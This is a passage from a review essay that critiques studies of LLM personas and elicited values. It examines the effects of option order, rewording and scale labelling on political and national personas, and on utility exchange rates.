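The Flowers team at INRIA, the French research institute where Kovač and colleagues work, has since tested newer open models. On its *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, Llama-3.3-70B has a rank-order stability of 0.81 and Qwen3-235B 0.68, both above the human figures in the table. Mixtral, the best model of 2024, scores only 0.28. But newer models are not always steadier, since Llama 4 Scout scores 0.50 and phi-4 only 0.10.

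The test has also changed. The Flowers team now gives each persona a different topic within a comparison and uses contexts of up to about 6,000 tokens (word fragments), which probably explains Mixtral's lower score. The team also uses one option order instead of several. A persona's particular reaction to that order can then recur in both contexts and be counted as stability, so the new scores may be slightly too high. The gap between 0.28 and 0.81 under the same test is still too large for the single order to explain.

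It is less clear whether a persona lasts through a conversation. *Model vs. User* (2026) used system prompts to steer assistants towards one value while the user pulled towards another. In the trade-off between self-direction and security, the assistant's value prevailed on average in all three models, but an average over the conversation would hide a decline in two of them. From the first turn to the last, the lead of the assistant's value shrank by 1.96 points on the study's scale for Qwen and by 0.73 for Llama-70B, while it grew by 0.29 for Llama-8B.

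*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports little drift in personas built from the profiles of World Values Survey respondents. However, it compares each persona's first two conversations with its complete history, which includes those two conversations, so the comparison understates any later change. The personas also ended up with different values from the people they were based on, which shows that a persona can be stable but inaccurate. The most common shift was from a balanced position towards "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security.

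Questionnaires may also overstate how strongly a model expresses a persona. *Stable Personas* (2026) measures a clinical trait instead of values. For personas with a strong form of the trait, self-ratings averaged between 25.8 and 31.3, depending on the model, while observer ratings averaged 20.0.

### Cover letters and job titles

Values can also show up in decisions, without any question about values. Khan and colleagues, whose opinion-survey experiment found large effects of reversing the scale, tested this with job applications. For each of Hofstede's six dimensions, they took 100 cover letters and had GPT-4o rewrite each in two opposed tones, such as individualist and collectivist, which produced 600 pairs in total. The same five models then rated the letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The researchers thought these roles should not change how a letter's quality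 is judged.

In separate comparisons, they changed the rating scale's length (four, five or six points), asked for a separate rating of each letter instead of a preference between two, or required two or three sentences of reasoning.

| Dimension | Role | Scale length | Comparative or separate rating | Reasoning required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.293 | 0.069 | 0.043 | 0.178 |
| Indulgence | 0.064 | 0.088 | 0.168 | 0.487 |
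| Long-term orientation | 0.367 | 0.067 | 0.053 | 0.770 |
| Masculinity | 0.088 | 0.031 | 0.076 | 0.283 |
| Power distance | 0.106 | 0.046 | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.338 | 0.043 | 0.102 | 0.298 |

The role and scale-length columns show standard deviations of three averages, one for each version. The other two columns show weighted differences between two averages. A standard deviation of 0.367 across three roles means the two most different roles were between 0.78 and 0.90 apart, so reading it as a difference would understate the role effect by more than half.

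The columns for role and scale length are directly comparable, and role had the larger effect on five of the six dimensions. For two groups of equal size, the standard deviation of their averages is half the difference between them. Khan and colleagues' formula doesn't match their description of it, so it is unclear whether the values in the last two columns have already been halved. Either way, requiring reasoning had a larger effect than role on indulgence, long-term orientation and masculinity and a smaller effect on the other three, while comparative rating had a larger effect than role only on indulgence.

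So the role effects are much larger than one kind of format effect and about the same size as another. They were statistically significant only on the individualism, long-term orientation and uncertainty avoidance dimensions.

The role prompts were also not quite neutral. The hiring manager works for "an organization focused on improvement and progress", which could easily favour a letter with a long-term outlook, while the career coach and the applicant have no such employer. At least part of the 0.367 may be a sensible response to that phrase. A cleaner control would give all three roles the same organisation.

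The reasoning condition is also flawed because its instruction puts the reasons before the rating, while the printed answer template puts the rating first. If the models followed the template, the instruction changed their ratings before they had written any reasons.

Khan and colleagues did not report role effects separately for each format, so we can't tell whether the hiring manager still differs from the coach when both have to explain their answers. The comparison requires this persona-by-wording interaction.

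### Steering towards national cultures

In the same study, Khan and colleagues tested whether a persona prompt can make a model answer like people from a given country. The prompt told the model to imagine being from that country and to convince readers that a typical person from there had chosen the answers. They reused the questions and countries from their opinion-survey experiment and measured the distance between sets of answers. On average, models were 6.14 times as far from the human populations as those populations were from each other. A second prompt, optimised by software using examples of human answers, reduced the ratio to 1.94.

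The first ratio, 6.14, is hard to believe. If national averages have a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, two countries typically differ by about 0.16 on a question. At 6.14 times that difference, the models would be almost a full scale length away from people on nearly every question. Even if 0.114 is the typical difference between two countries, the distance would be 0.7, while a model that answered at random would be only about 0.4 to 0.5 away. An error in coding or scaling seems more likely than personas doing so much worse than chance. The ratio of 1.94 implies a distance of about 0.3, which is plausible but still poor.

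Neither ratio isolates the effect of the persona. The calculation pools distances between models and people, so a model could move towards Brazil when told to be Brazilian and still be far from every country. A direct test would check whether the Brazilian persona is closer to Brazilians than the default assistant and the Japanese persona are.

Newer studies of national personas use larger models but do not always measure the noise. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) gave Hofstede's questionnaire to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and six other models, with and without personas for six countries. It used 50 runs per model and country because Hofstede recommends 50 respondents, but repeating one prompt reduces only sampling noise. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models on 101 questions for 13 country conditions.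 Its 21,008 responses include only one for each combination of question, country, model and prompt, so sampling noise cannot be estimated from repeats.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured that noise for 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked ten questions that place countries on a map of cultural values. Every system prompt cast the model as an unspecified human being, but the tone was neutral, friendly or combative, and each tone had ten phrasings. For each model and question, they computed

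noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt)/σ_culture

where σ_seed is the spread over repeated runs, σ_prompt the spread over the 30 prompts and σ_culture the spread between the models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 usable combinations of model and question, and for 6 of GPT-4o's 10 questions. Tone alone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.41 units on the map, about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although it moved one small Qwen model by only 0.11.

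Nguyen and Ahmad point out that adding the two spreads is deliberately pessimistic, because independent errors partly cancel. The ratio also describes an answer to a single prompt, so a national persona and the unspecified human being might still be distinguishable if both were averaged over the same 30 variations.

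## Political personas tested across option orders and prompt templates

To test whether a persona's effect holds across prompt formats, researchers have to ask every question with and without the persona in each format. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia did this using policy choices made by 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults, each of whom had made 20 choices between two proposals. They had a model answer in each person's place, using a prompt that gave the person's age, sex and political self-placement, written only as a number such as 7/10. They then repeated every choice with the self-placement removed, with the two proposals in reverse order, and with both changes.

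Without the self-placement, the persona still has an age and a sex, so the experiment isolates the political part of the persona rather than restoring the default assistant. The table shows the share of choices that changed when the proposals swapped places, first with the self-placement in the prompt and then without it.

| Model | Chile | France | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 22.1% / 16.6% | 21.2% / 12.3% | 28.4% / 17.6% |
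| Qwen3 32B | 31.1% / 31.2% | 24.1% / 18.7% | 26.3% / 23.4% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 21.4% / 22.0% | 22.1% / 25.9% | 23.9% / 30.2% |

The self-placement made Gemma more sensitive to option order in all three countries, by 5.5 to 10.8 points, and made Ministral slightly less sensitive. A noise floor measured without it would therefore be too low for Gemma's political personas and too high for Ministral's. Random sampling contributes almost nothing here. In a side test at temperature zero with a smaller Qwen model, repeating a prompt changed 0.55% of first choices. Showing that model a list of its own earlier choices changed 18.4%, so running a questionnaire as one conversation instead of as separate questions is also a format change worth checking.

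The intervals around these figures depend on what the researchers treat as a sample. When they resampled only the people, the 95% interval for Gemma's 22.1% in Chile ran from 21.6% to 22.6%. When they let the proposals vary as well, it ran from 19.4% to 25.9%.

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia do not report how many choices changed when they added the self-placement, which would be the natural figure to compare with the order effect. They looked for its effect on whole groups instead. They fitted a map that places each simulated person according to their choices, then trained a classifier to tell left-wing from right-wing personas by their map position, age, sex and region. In Chile, the classifier was right for 65% to 93% of personas when the prompt included the self-placement and for 52% to 56% when it did not. Always guessing "left" would have been right for 57%. Accuracy improved in all three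 models and both option orders, so the effect is detectable and does not reverse when the order changes. In France and Brazil, where most respondents were on the left, always guessing "left" is right for about 80%, and the classifier seldom beat that, so the evidence for this effect comes from Chile.

### How a group pattern survives when single choices flip

A second analysis shows more directly which policies divide the personas. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia fitted utilities to the proposals separately for left-wing and right-wing personas, using the Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to the Thurstonian model. They subtracted the left-wing utilities from the right-wing ones to score how much more the right-wing personas favored each proposal, and correlated these scores with the corresponding scores for the real respondents.

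For Qwen in Chile, the correlation was −0.44 with the proposals in their original order and −0.47 with them swapped, even though swapping changed 31% of the choices. Why the correlation is negative is a separate puzzle. It can stay this stable because order bias cancels in two ways. A proposal is listed first in some pairs and second in others, so a bias towards option A helps it about as often as it hurts it. Any remaining bias shifts both groups' utilities in the same direction, so it disappears when one group's utilities are subtracted from the other's.

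Suppose right-wing personas choose a lower fuel tax over a new hospital 70% of the time when the tax cut comes first and 50% when it comes second, while left-wing personas choose it 40% and 20% of the time. Swapping the options changes at least a fifth of the choices in each group, but the gap between the groups is 30 points in both orders.

The first kind of cancelling needs a lot of data. Each proposal came up about 220 times among right-wing personas in Chile but only about 50 times in Brazil, where Qwen's correlation fell from 0.41 to 0.04 after the swap.

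That drop is harder to interpret than a plain failure of the second standard, which requires the same result in every format, because the French and Brazilian data files always list the real person's choice first. A model that always picked option A would match every human choice in the original order, for a correlation of 1, and none after the swap, for a correlation of −1, without using the persona at all. Qwen picked A 58% of the time in Brazil, so the 0.41 is probably too high and the 0.04 too low, and neither is a fair estimate of the persona's effect. The Chilean file does not have this problem.

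### A scale with no labels on its ends

The negative correlation in Chile means that personas with high, right-wing numbers preferred the proposals that real left-wing Chileans prefer. The left-wing and right-wing personas differed about twice as much as real left-wing and right-wing Chileans do, so Qwen was using the number, but apparently treating high numbers as left-wing. If the number had had no effect, the personas would have differed little and the correlation would have been near zero.

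The only change Fuentes-Jofre and Candia made to test this was to add a few words to the same line of the prompt, which said that 1 meant extreme left and 10 (or 5, on the French and Brazilian scales) meant extreme right.

| Qwen3 32B | Chile | France | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, bare number (original / swapped) | −0.44 / −0.47 | 0.49 / 0.23 | 0.41 / 0.04 |
| Correlation, labelled ends (original / swapped) | 0.41 / 0.39 | 0.83 / 0.60 | 0.77 / 0.60 |
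| Choices changed by the labels | 28.1% | 20.5% | 22.4% |
| Choices changed by swapping, bare number | 31.1% | 24.1% | 26.3% |
| Choices changed by swapping, labelled ends | 25.5% | 37.5% | 43.1% |

The labels changed nearly as many choices as swapping the proposals did. In Chile they almost completely reversed the pattern, as one would expect if the model had been reading the scale backwards, though that explanation is still a guess. All three models had negative correlations in Chile, but the researchers tried the labels only on Qwen, and only after seeing the odd result.

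A study that described personas with the bare number and checked only the option order would have wrongly reported that right-wing personas push Qwen to the left in Chile. The effect would have had the same sign in both orders and an interval that excludes zero. Averaging over more option orders could not have exposed the mistake, because it came from the description of the person, not from the question.

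The 20.5% to 28.1% should not count as part of the noise floor, because adding labels to the scale is closer to correcting the persona than to rephrasing it. Without labels, 7/10 can describe someone on the left or someone on the right, depending on which end of the scale is the left. With labels, it is clear which one the model should play.

A clearer persona did not always make individual choices more stable. With the labels, swapping the order of the proposals changed fewer choices in Chile but more in France and Brazil, where the bias towards option A grew stronger. The reported changes in agreement with the real respondents imply that Qwen picked A about 66% of the time in France and 68% in Brazil, up from 57% and 58%. The division between left and right still became clearer in both orders in those two countries.

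### Ideology labels against reordering and rewording

In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) used a more explicit cue than a number on a scale. They had seven open models answer the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 synthetic personas, which were short descriptions of people such as a history student or a business owner. Then they inserted "right leaning authoritarian" or "left leaning libertarian" into every description and ran the test again. Wright and colleagues had already found that naming an orientation shifts models' positions on this test, but this experiment allows a direct comparison with format changes, because its robustness checks measure format effects in the same units.

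For those checks, Bernardelle and colleagues tested 20,000 of the personas with the answer options in four orders and, separately, with four prompt templates. In the original template, they asked the model to respond from the persona's perspective. In the others, they asked for the model's opinion while taking on the persona, asked which position the persona would most likely take, or opened with "You are" and the persona description.

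Both axes of the test run from −10 to 10, with positive numbers for right-wing views on the economic axis and authoritarian views on the social axis. The table gives the average shift on the economic axis, then the social axis. The last column shows how far the average position moved, in either direction, between the original template and the other three.

| Model | Right-authoritarian label | Left-libertarian label | Rewording |
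|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +1.42, +2.66 | +0.68, −1.25 | 0.39, 1.51 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.82, +1.83 | +1.12, −1.09 | 0.40, 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.59, +1.36 | +2.83, −0.40 | 0.19, 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52, +3.71 | −0.74, −0.95 | 0.52, 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67, +7.18 | −1.02, −1.90 | 0.40, 0.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +5.20, +6.87 | −0.90, −1.89 | 0.45, 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +5.55, +6.88 | −1.77, −2.35 | 0.11, 0.31 |

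In the large models, the right-authoritarian label moved the average at least eleven times as far as rewording did. On Mistral 7B's social axis, it moved the average farther than rewording did, but less than twice as far. The left-libertarian label had smaller effects, and on Mistral's social axis its effect was smaller than that of rewording. The two labels may differ partly because all the models started in the left-libertarian quadrant and had less room to move further into it.

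A persona can have a much larger effect than rewording and still move a model in the wrong direction. The left-libertarian label moved Qwen2.5 7B to the economic right by 2.83 points, nearly fifteen times its shift under rewording. The model may have interpreted "libertarian" in the American sense of favouring free markets.

Larger models were mostly steadier when the options changed order. Reordering moved Llama 3.1 70B by 0.10 points on the economic axis and 0.05 on the social one. But rewording moved it by 0.40 and 0.54, and larger models were no longer steadier than smaller ones under rewording. Bernardelle and colleagues' composite stability score was 0.800 for both the 7-billion and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen. The earlier evidence that sensitivity falls with size therefore seems more reliable for option order than for rewording, and a large model that passes an order check could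 still fail a rewording check.

Persona effects are harder to separate from template effects when the personas have no ideological label. In Mistral 7B, the average persona was 1.57 points from the centre of all the personas, and rewording the template moved that centre by the same distance. For Qwen2.5 72B, the figures were 1.28 and 0.35. So comparing one persona under "You are" with another under "which position would this person take" could show a difference caused only by the wording, at least in Mistral.

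Bernardelle and colleagues varied the option order and prompt template only for personas without political labels. Their checks therefore show how much the baseline moves, but not whether the right-authoritarian label adds seven points under every template or seven under one and three under another. The 200,000 descriptions do not reduce that persona-by-wording interaction. Every p-value in the comparison of labels was below 0.001, but the researchers rightly put little weight on them. Even if they had repeated the labels under all four templates, a sign-flip test could not have given a p-value below 2/16, or 0.125. The case for the large shifts rests on their size. A new template seems very unlikely to wipe out a seven-point shift in a model whose baseline moves by about half a point, but it could quite possibly wipe out the one-point shifts in the small models.

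The labels also name the axes that the test measures, much as Kovač and colleagues' prompts told models which values to hold. These labels show roughly how far a persona can shift a model's answers. In a quick trial with GPT-5.1 and 100 personas, the answers moved in the same directions, again with a larger shift to the authoritarian right.

### From one set of questions to another

If a persona changes a model's values, and not just its answers to a particular list, its effect on some questions should help predict its effect on others. Bernardelle and colleagues' results for subtler personas are mixed on this point. Descriptions connected with business moved answers to the right and those connected with history moved them to the left, but the differences came mainly from a few statements, most of them economic. For example, business personas were less likely to agree that land shouldn't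 be bought and sold. A study that used different statements could have found a much larger or smaller effect for the same personas.

Zhou and colleagues studied how training a base model into an assistant changes the effects of persona attributes on its answers. They varied 57 attributes one at a time and measured each effect as a change in the log-odds of choosing answer A. They then fitted the relationship between the base model's effects and the assistant's on 181 questions and tested its predictions on 45 new ones.

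The simplest rule multiplies every effect by the same number. On a measure where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than assuming that personas have no effect, this rule scored between 0.64 and 0.79 in seven pairs of models. Giving each attribute its own multiplier for each type of question raised the score most in OLMo-3, by 0.031, followed by Tülu (0.021) and Qwen2.5 (0.013). In two pairs there was practically no gain. Only the gains for OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 were still significant after the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the fit and for testing seven pairs. Both exceed 0.01, the reference size the researchers had fixed beforehand, so these two results meet the fourth standard as well as the first, if one accepts that reference.

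The attributes behave differently. Training OLMo-3 to follow instructions strengthened the attribute's effect in 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but weakened the effect of gender in all three question types.

Predictions for a single question were still poor. In OLMo-3, the typical error was 1.05 log-odds with one multiplier and 1.01 with separate ones, about the difference between choosing A 50% of the time and 73% of the time. Applying the rule to a new question also requires knowing how the persona affected the base model on that question. The rule does not show that a persona's effect on tax questions predicts its effect on immigration questions, which a claim about political values in general would require.

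Rewording damaged even this limited kind of generalisation. When Zhou and colleagues reworded the prompt, new multipliers fitted to that wording beat the old ones in all six pairs they tested, even after the old ones were rescaled to the new overall strength. When they changed only the worked examples in the prompt, the old pattern was still useful in four of the six. A researcher who rewrites a persona prompt should therefore measure its effects again.

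### Asking the same persona twice

All these comparisons assume that a persona gives roughly the same answer when asked the same question again. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared the consistency of personas with that of people. In one of its surveys, 622 Americans answered 14 political questions, and most answered them again ten days later. The researchers gave Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 26B these respondents' age, gender, race, education, party and ideology.

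Reliability here is the expected correlation between two independent answers from the same persona, divided by the same correlation for people. Plain demographic personas reached 0.52 of the human level on Qwen and 0.98 on Gemma. Common ways of making personas more varied, such as raising the temperature or adding a life story, left Qwen between 0.33 and 0.59. Those Qwen personas moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint on 14.9% to 18.1% of answers with no time passing, compared with 8.1% for people over ten days.

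High reliability is easy to produce artificially, though. Bang and colleagues raise each answer's probability to a power and rescale, which makes the most likely answer even more likely. With the setting they chose, a 60–40 split between two answers becomes about 94–6. Agreement between answers to two identical prompts also doesn't show whether changing the format would change the answers.

Retesting with reworded questions is a better check of reliability than repeating identical prompts. Bang and colleagues designed personas that also state how closely the person follows politics, what they value and where they disagree with their own party. With identical prompts, these personas scored 0.95 for reliability on Qwen and 1.24 on Gemma. With reworded questions, they scored 0.90 and 1.01, so about a twentieth of the apparent reliability on Qwen and nearly a fifth on Gemma depended on the exact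 wording. Every other type of persona also became less reliable with reworded questions, scoring at most 0.86 on Qwen and 0.91 on Gemma.

The extra details had to be about politics to work. As a control, the researchers added hobbies and routines in the same form, and the answers matched the correlations between people's opinions much less well.

Personas from a newer closed model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, followed the party line more closely than those from either open model. Party explained 7.6 times as much of the variation in their answers as it did among people. Personas keep the same party when retested, so their retest reliability cannot be lower than the share of variation that party explains. If party explained 10% of the variation among people, for instance, it would explain 76% among GPT-6.1-Sol's personas, and their reliability would be at least 0.76. Personas can therefore be very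 reliable because they exaggerate party differences.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found the same combination in a larger sample. They built 14,000 personas from respondents to the European Social Survey in 28 countries and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini 15 questions about attitudes. The persona's attributes explained 70% of the variance in Gemini's answers and 73% in GPT-5-mini's, but only 19% in the real respondents' answers. The variance across repeats of the same prompt was only 12% of the variance that the attributes left unexplained in people. If the 12% figure holds for GPT-5-mini, its retest reliability would be about 0.85.

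Results like these easily meet the first standard. There is so little random variation that a few repeats are enough to detect almost any difference between two personas. It remains uncertain whether such a difference depends on how the prompt is worded, including the persona itself.

When Suchecki and Florès also withheld the three most influential attributes from the description, the persona explained about half as much variation. When they withheld only the most influential attribute, the second-ranked one became the most influential for 13 of the 15 questions. The attribute closest in meaning to the question usually had the most influence. The effect of any one attribute therefore depends on what else the prompt contains. A political label that shifts answers a lot when given alone may add little to a profile that already lists the person's values.

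## Utilities fitted to paired choices: stability under rewording and reordering

A fitted utility draws on many choices, so it should be steadier than any single answer. In Fuentes-Jofre and Candia's Chilean data, left-wing and right-wing personas remained divided after a swap that changed 31% of Qwen's choices. Most claims about elicited utilities depend on errors cancelling out like this, which helps rankings much more than it helps the trade-offs researchers calculate.

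### From 9,000 comparisons to a ranking

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues ask the model about only 9,000 or so. They fit utilities to a random set of pairs, then repeatedly add a batch and refit, choosing pairs whose outcomes seem close in utility or have had few comparisons. To test the result, they check how often the utilities predict the model's usual choice on pairs left out of the fit. This accuracy rises with model size.

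They also look for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, while the largest models did so in fewer than 1%. So the largest models' choices are highly consistent with one another under one prompt. A second prompt could produce equally consistent choices but a different ranking, which is why the robustness checks matter.

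### Checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini

Mazeika and colleagues refitted the utilities of these two models under several kinds of change:

- translations into six other languages, for seven in all
- altered capitals, punctuation and spacing, and typing errors
- different phrasings of the question, such as "Which option do you prefer?"
- other labels for the options, such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2
- long software logs placed before the question

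They then correlated the mean utilities between every pair of versions. They present the correlations as heatmaps and describe them as high throughout. In the text, they give a figure only for temperature, where the correlation stayed above 0.99. The number of repeats affected GPT-4o's utilities more than temperature did.

Each heatmap includes a set of random utilities as a baseline. This baseline shows that two unrelated rankings do not automatically agree, but few people would expect them to. The agreement between two fresh runs of an unchanged prompt would be a better baseline.

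Such runs might agree less than the heatmaps suggest. In an online discussion of the paper, its first author recalled that utilities fitted to a selection of pairs correlated at 0.90 to 0.97 with utilities fitted to all of them. If two studies each selected their own pairs and their errors were independent, their utilities would correlate at only about 0.81 to 0.94, even with the same prompt. The correlations above 0.99 may therefore come from runs that used mostly the same pairs and shared most of their errors.

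The test with software logs also does not rule out sizeable changes. As the logs grew over ten checkpoints, the utilities of seven outcomes in GPT-4o-mini drifted with slopes between −0.06 and 0.07, which Mazeika and colleagues call minimal. If those slopes are per checkpoint, two outcomes that started with equal utilities and drifted at the two extreme slopes would end 1.17 apart. With spreads of 1, that would shift the choice between them from 50–50 to 80–20.

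### What a high correlation leaves out

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) shows that scores can correlate highly across the two orders of a pair even when some choices change. Swapping the two statements changed the model's choice on 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another, yet the scores from the two orders correlated at 0.982. Random variation explains little of these changes, because repeating 493 identical requests changed the winner in only 1.4% of cases. The paper contrasts its system with ordinary language models, so these figures are better evidence of the general point about correlation than of the size of the order effect in GPT-4o.

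Exchange rates are more fragile than rankings. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly 10 Christian lives for one atheist's. To get these rates, they ask about different numbers of people and fit a curve for each group X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

Here N is the number of lives saved, b_X is the utility of saving one, and the slope a_X measures how quickly utility grows with the number. If groups X and Y have the same slope a, the number of X lives that equal one Y life is

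e^((b_Y − b_X)/a)

With a slope of 0.5, an exchange rate of 10 to 1 requires a utility gap of 1.15. The fitted utilities run from about −3 to 3, so an error of 0.2 in that gap would hardly affect a correlation, but it would change the exchange rate to 6.7 to 1 or 15 to 1. With a slope of 0.25, the same error would multiply or divide the rate by 2.2.

When a model's utilities change little with the number of lives, its curve is flat, and dividing by the slope also turns a modest difference between two groups into an extreme exchange rate. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which refitted utilities on newer models, partly checks for this by testing whether saving more members of the same religion, species or country receives a higher utility. A curve can pass this test and still be nearly flat, so a study of exchange rates should report the slopes too.

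That study also counts an unparseable reply as half a vote for each option. This keeps such pairs in the data, but it makes a refusal to compare two religions look the same as valuing them equally. A persona that refuses less often than the default assistant could then appear to have stronger preferences.

### Always picking A

When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A regardless of which option was listed first. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o expresses indifference by always picking A when the format does not allow a tie. Other models may use a different letter. In a sample of pairs on which the model had no clear favourite, GPT-4o often leaned towards A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly towards B.

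Their main evidence is that, across many models, utilities fitted to choices averaged over both orders predicted unseen choices much better than utilities fitted without averaging. But averaging would also help if the models simply favored one position, so the better fit cannot show which explanation is right.

*DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting language models that judge pairs of responses, treats the order effect as a bias of this kind. It adds a constant b to the difference between the two scores, with b positive if the model favours the response that comes first. Researchers can estimate b separately from the scores unless some set of scores would have exactly the same effect as b, and asking about even one pair in both orders rules that out. The table shows how often a Thurstonian model with the same kind of bias picks the better outcome when b and both spreads are 1.

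| Utility gap | Better outcome first | Better outcome second | Order effect | Average | No bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 24% | 52 points | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 92% | 50% | 42 points | 71% | 76% |
| 2 | 98% | 76% | 22 points | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 92% | 8 points | 96% | 98% |

The order effect falls from 52 points to 8 as the gap grows, even though the bias stays the same. A constant bias would therefore also explain the car example. The bias towards A would decide the choice at $3,000, where the two options are close, but would be too weak to do so at $1,000 and $10,000. The example does count against a simpler explanation, that GPT-4o ignores the options on a fixed share of questions, because order would then matter as much at $10,000 as at $3,000.

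The meaning of "indifference" is also unclear here. Suppose GPT-4o always answers A when choosing between $4,000 and the car, as it does with $3,000. If it were strictly indifferent in both cases, it would value $3,000 and $4,000 equally, but it would surely take the larger sum if asked to choose between them. So "indifference" could only mean that the difference in value between the options is too small to overcome the model's tendency to answer A, which is very close to the bias explanation.

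Adding a "no preference" option would better test whether always picking A expresses indifference. If it does, GPT-4o should choose "no preference" at $3,000 and still choose the car or the money at $1,000 and $10,000. Khan and colleagues' comparison of countries, in which GPT-4o always chose "No preference", cannot settle this, because the model may have been avoiding a ranking of human lives. A choice between a car and a sum of money would not raise that problem.

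The consistent direction of the order effect does not settle the dispute either, since a fixed bias and a fixed way of expressing indifference would both produce it. The direction was not consistent in *JEV versus LLMs*, where the model leaned towards the second statement by 3.6 points in one study and had almost no average lean in the other, although nearly the same share of choices changed in both.

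The dispute makes little difference to rankings, because the averages in the table rise with the utility gap just as the unbiased figures do, only a little more slowly. It can matter a great deal for magnitudes when the bias is strong. In the online discussion, a reader who reran the released code reported that GPT-4o-mini chose to receive $30 over saving someone from a terminal illness 68% of the time, but chose to save the person 99.999% of the time when the options swapped places. Averaging the two rates at which it chose to save the person, 32% and 99.999%, gives only 66%. Averaging the log-odds instead, which treats the difference as a constant bias, gives 99.5%.

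The first author could not reproduce the 68% and found that GPT-4o-mini chose the life more than 95% of the time. When the reader tried again, identical requests sometimes split about 60–40 in favour of the money and sometimes about 90–10 in favour of the life, and the model tended to keep to one pattern for several requests in a row. Ten answers collected within a minute may therefore provide much less information than ten independent ones, so spreading the repeats over time would help.

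### Lives saved and lives lost

The same reader had a more basic objection, that the model might not understand the question as a trade-off. The model must say which of two "observations about the state of the world" it would prefer. One option might say that some people from the United States are saved from terminal illness, and the other that some people from Japan are. A model could read these as two pieces of good news that can both be true. The reader therefore rewrote each option to state explicitly that one group was saved and the other died.

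The table shows the value of one life implied by GPT-4o's choices, with a Japanese life set to 1 in the first two rows and an atheist's life set to 1 in the last two.

| Group | Original wording | Both outcomes spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerians | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Americans | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslims | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Christians | 0.17 | 0.73 |

One Japanese life was worth 6.2 American lives with the original wording but only 1.7 with the new wording. On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios, that gap shrank by about 72%, and the gap between atheists and Christians shrank by about 82%. The reader concluded that the rankings might hold across wordings but the magnitudes do not.

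The evidence against the magnitudes is much stronger than the evidence for the rankings. Each half of the table ranks only three groups, including the one set to 1, and three groups would keep the same order by chance one time in six. Even with the original wording, the reader's rates of 6.2 and 5.9 are well below the "roughly 10" in the paper. Part of the difference may be due to rounding, and part to reading the model's probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. The first author said that repeated runs of the original code gave nearly identical rates.

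The first author replied that the prompt was meant to compare states of the world against an assumed baseline. Making the options mutually exclusive describes different states, so the utilities may change. A smaller edit, adding that the people "would otherwise die", had left the magnitudes fairly stable. The author also argued that this wording already implied a choice between the two groups.

These two defences are difficult to combine. If the original question already implied that saving one group meant losing the other, then stating this explicitly was only a format change, and the exchange rates failed the test. If the original question was only about which news was better, the new wording made it a different question, and the rates could differ without any error. But then the original rates do not show how many Americans GPT-4o would sacrifice for one Japanese person. Either way, the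 claim about trading 10 lives for one needs better evidence.

The first author also accepted that the models do not have a single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. The author likened the two sets of answers to people's quick and considered judgements. Persona studies therefore need to hold reasoning fixed. If a villain persona answers with a single letter and the default assistant reasons first, the difference between their exchange rates could come entirely from the reasoning.

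### Newer models

A later rerun of the exchange-rate method on newer models happened to test rewording, because it included both "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens". Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" most among the immigration-related categories and "illegal aliens" almost least. For GPT-5, the reported ratios imply that an undocumented immigrant's life was worth roughly 11 times an illegal alien's. The two phrases refer to much the same people but have very different political associations, so the models may be responding to the tone of the words. A persona that changes how a model reacts to loaded terms could therefore seem to change how it values people.

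In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of change on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked each model to choose between every pair of 50 outcomes, ten times in each order. The model either answered the bare question or chose while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. It could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing.

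The rankings of all 50 outcomes correlated at 0.96 on average between settings. Even so, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and the correlations were lower than 0.96 within four of the six topics:

| Topic | Average over pairs of settings | Most different pair |
|---|---|---|
| World events | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| AI agency | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Money | 0.94 | 0.86 |
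| Self-preservation | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Animals | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Human life | 0.88 | 0.71 |

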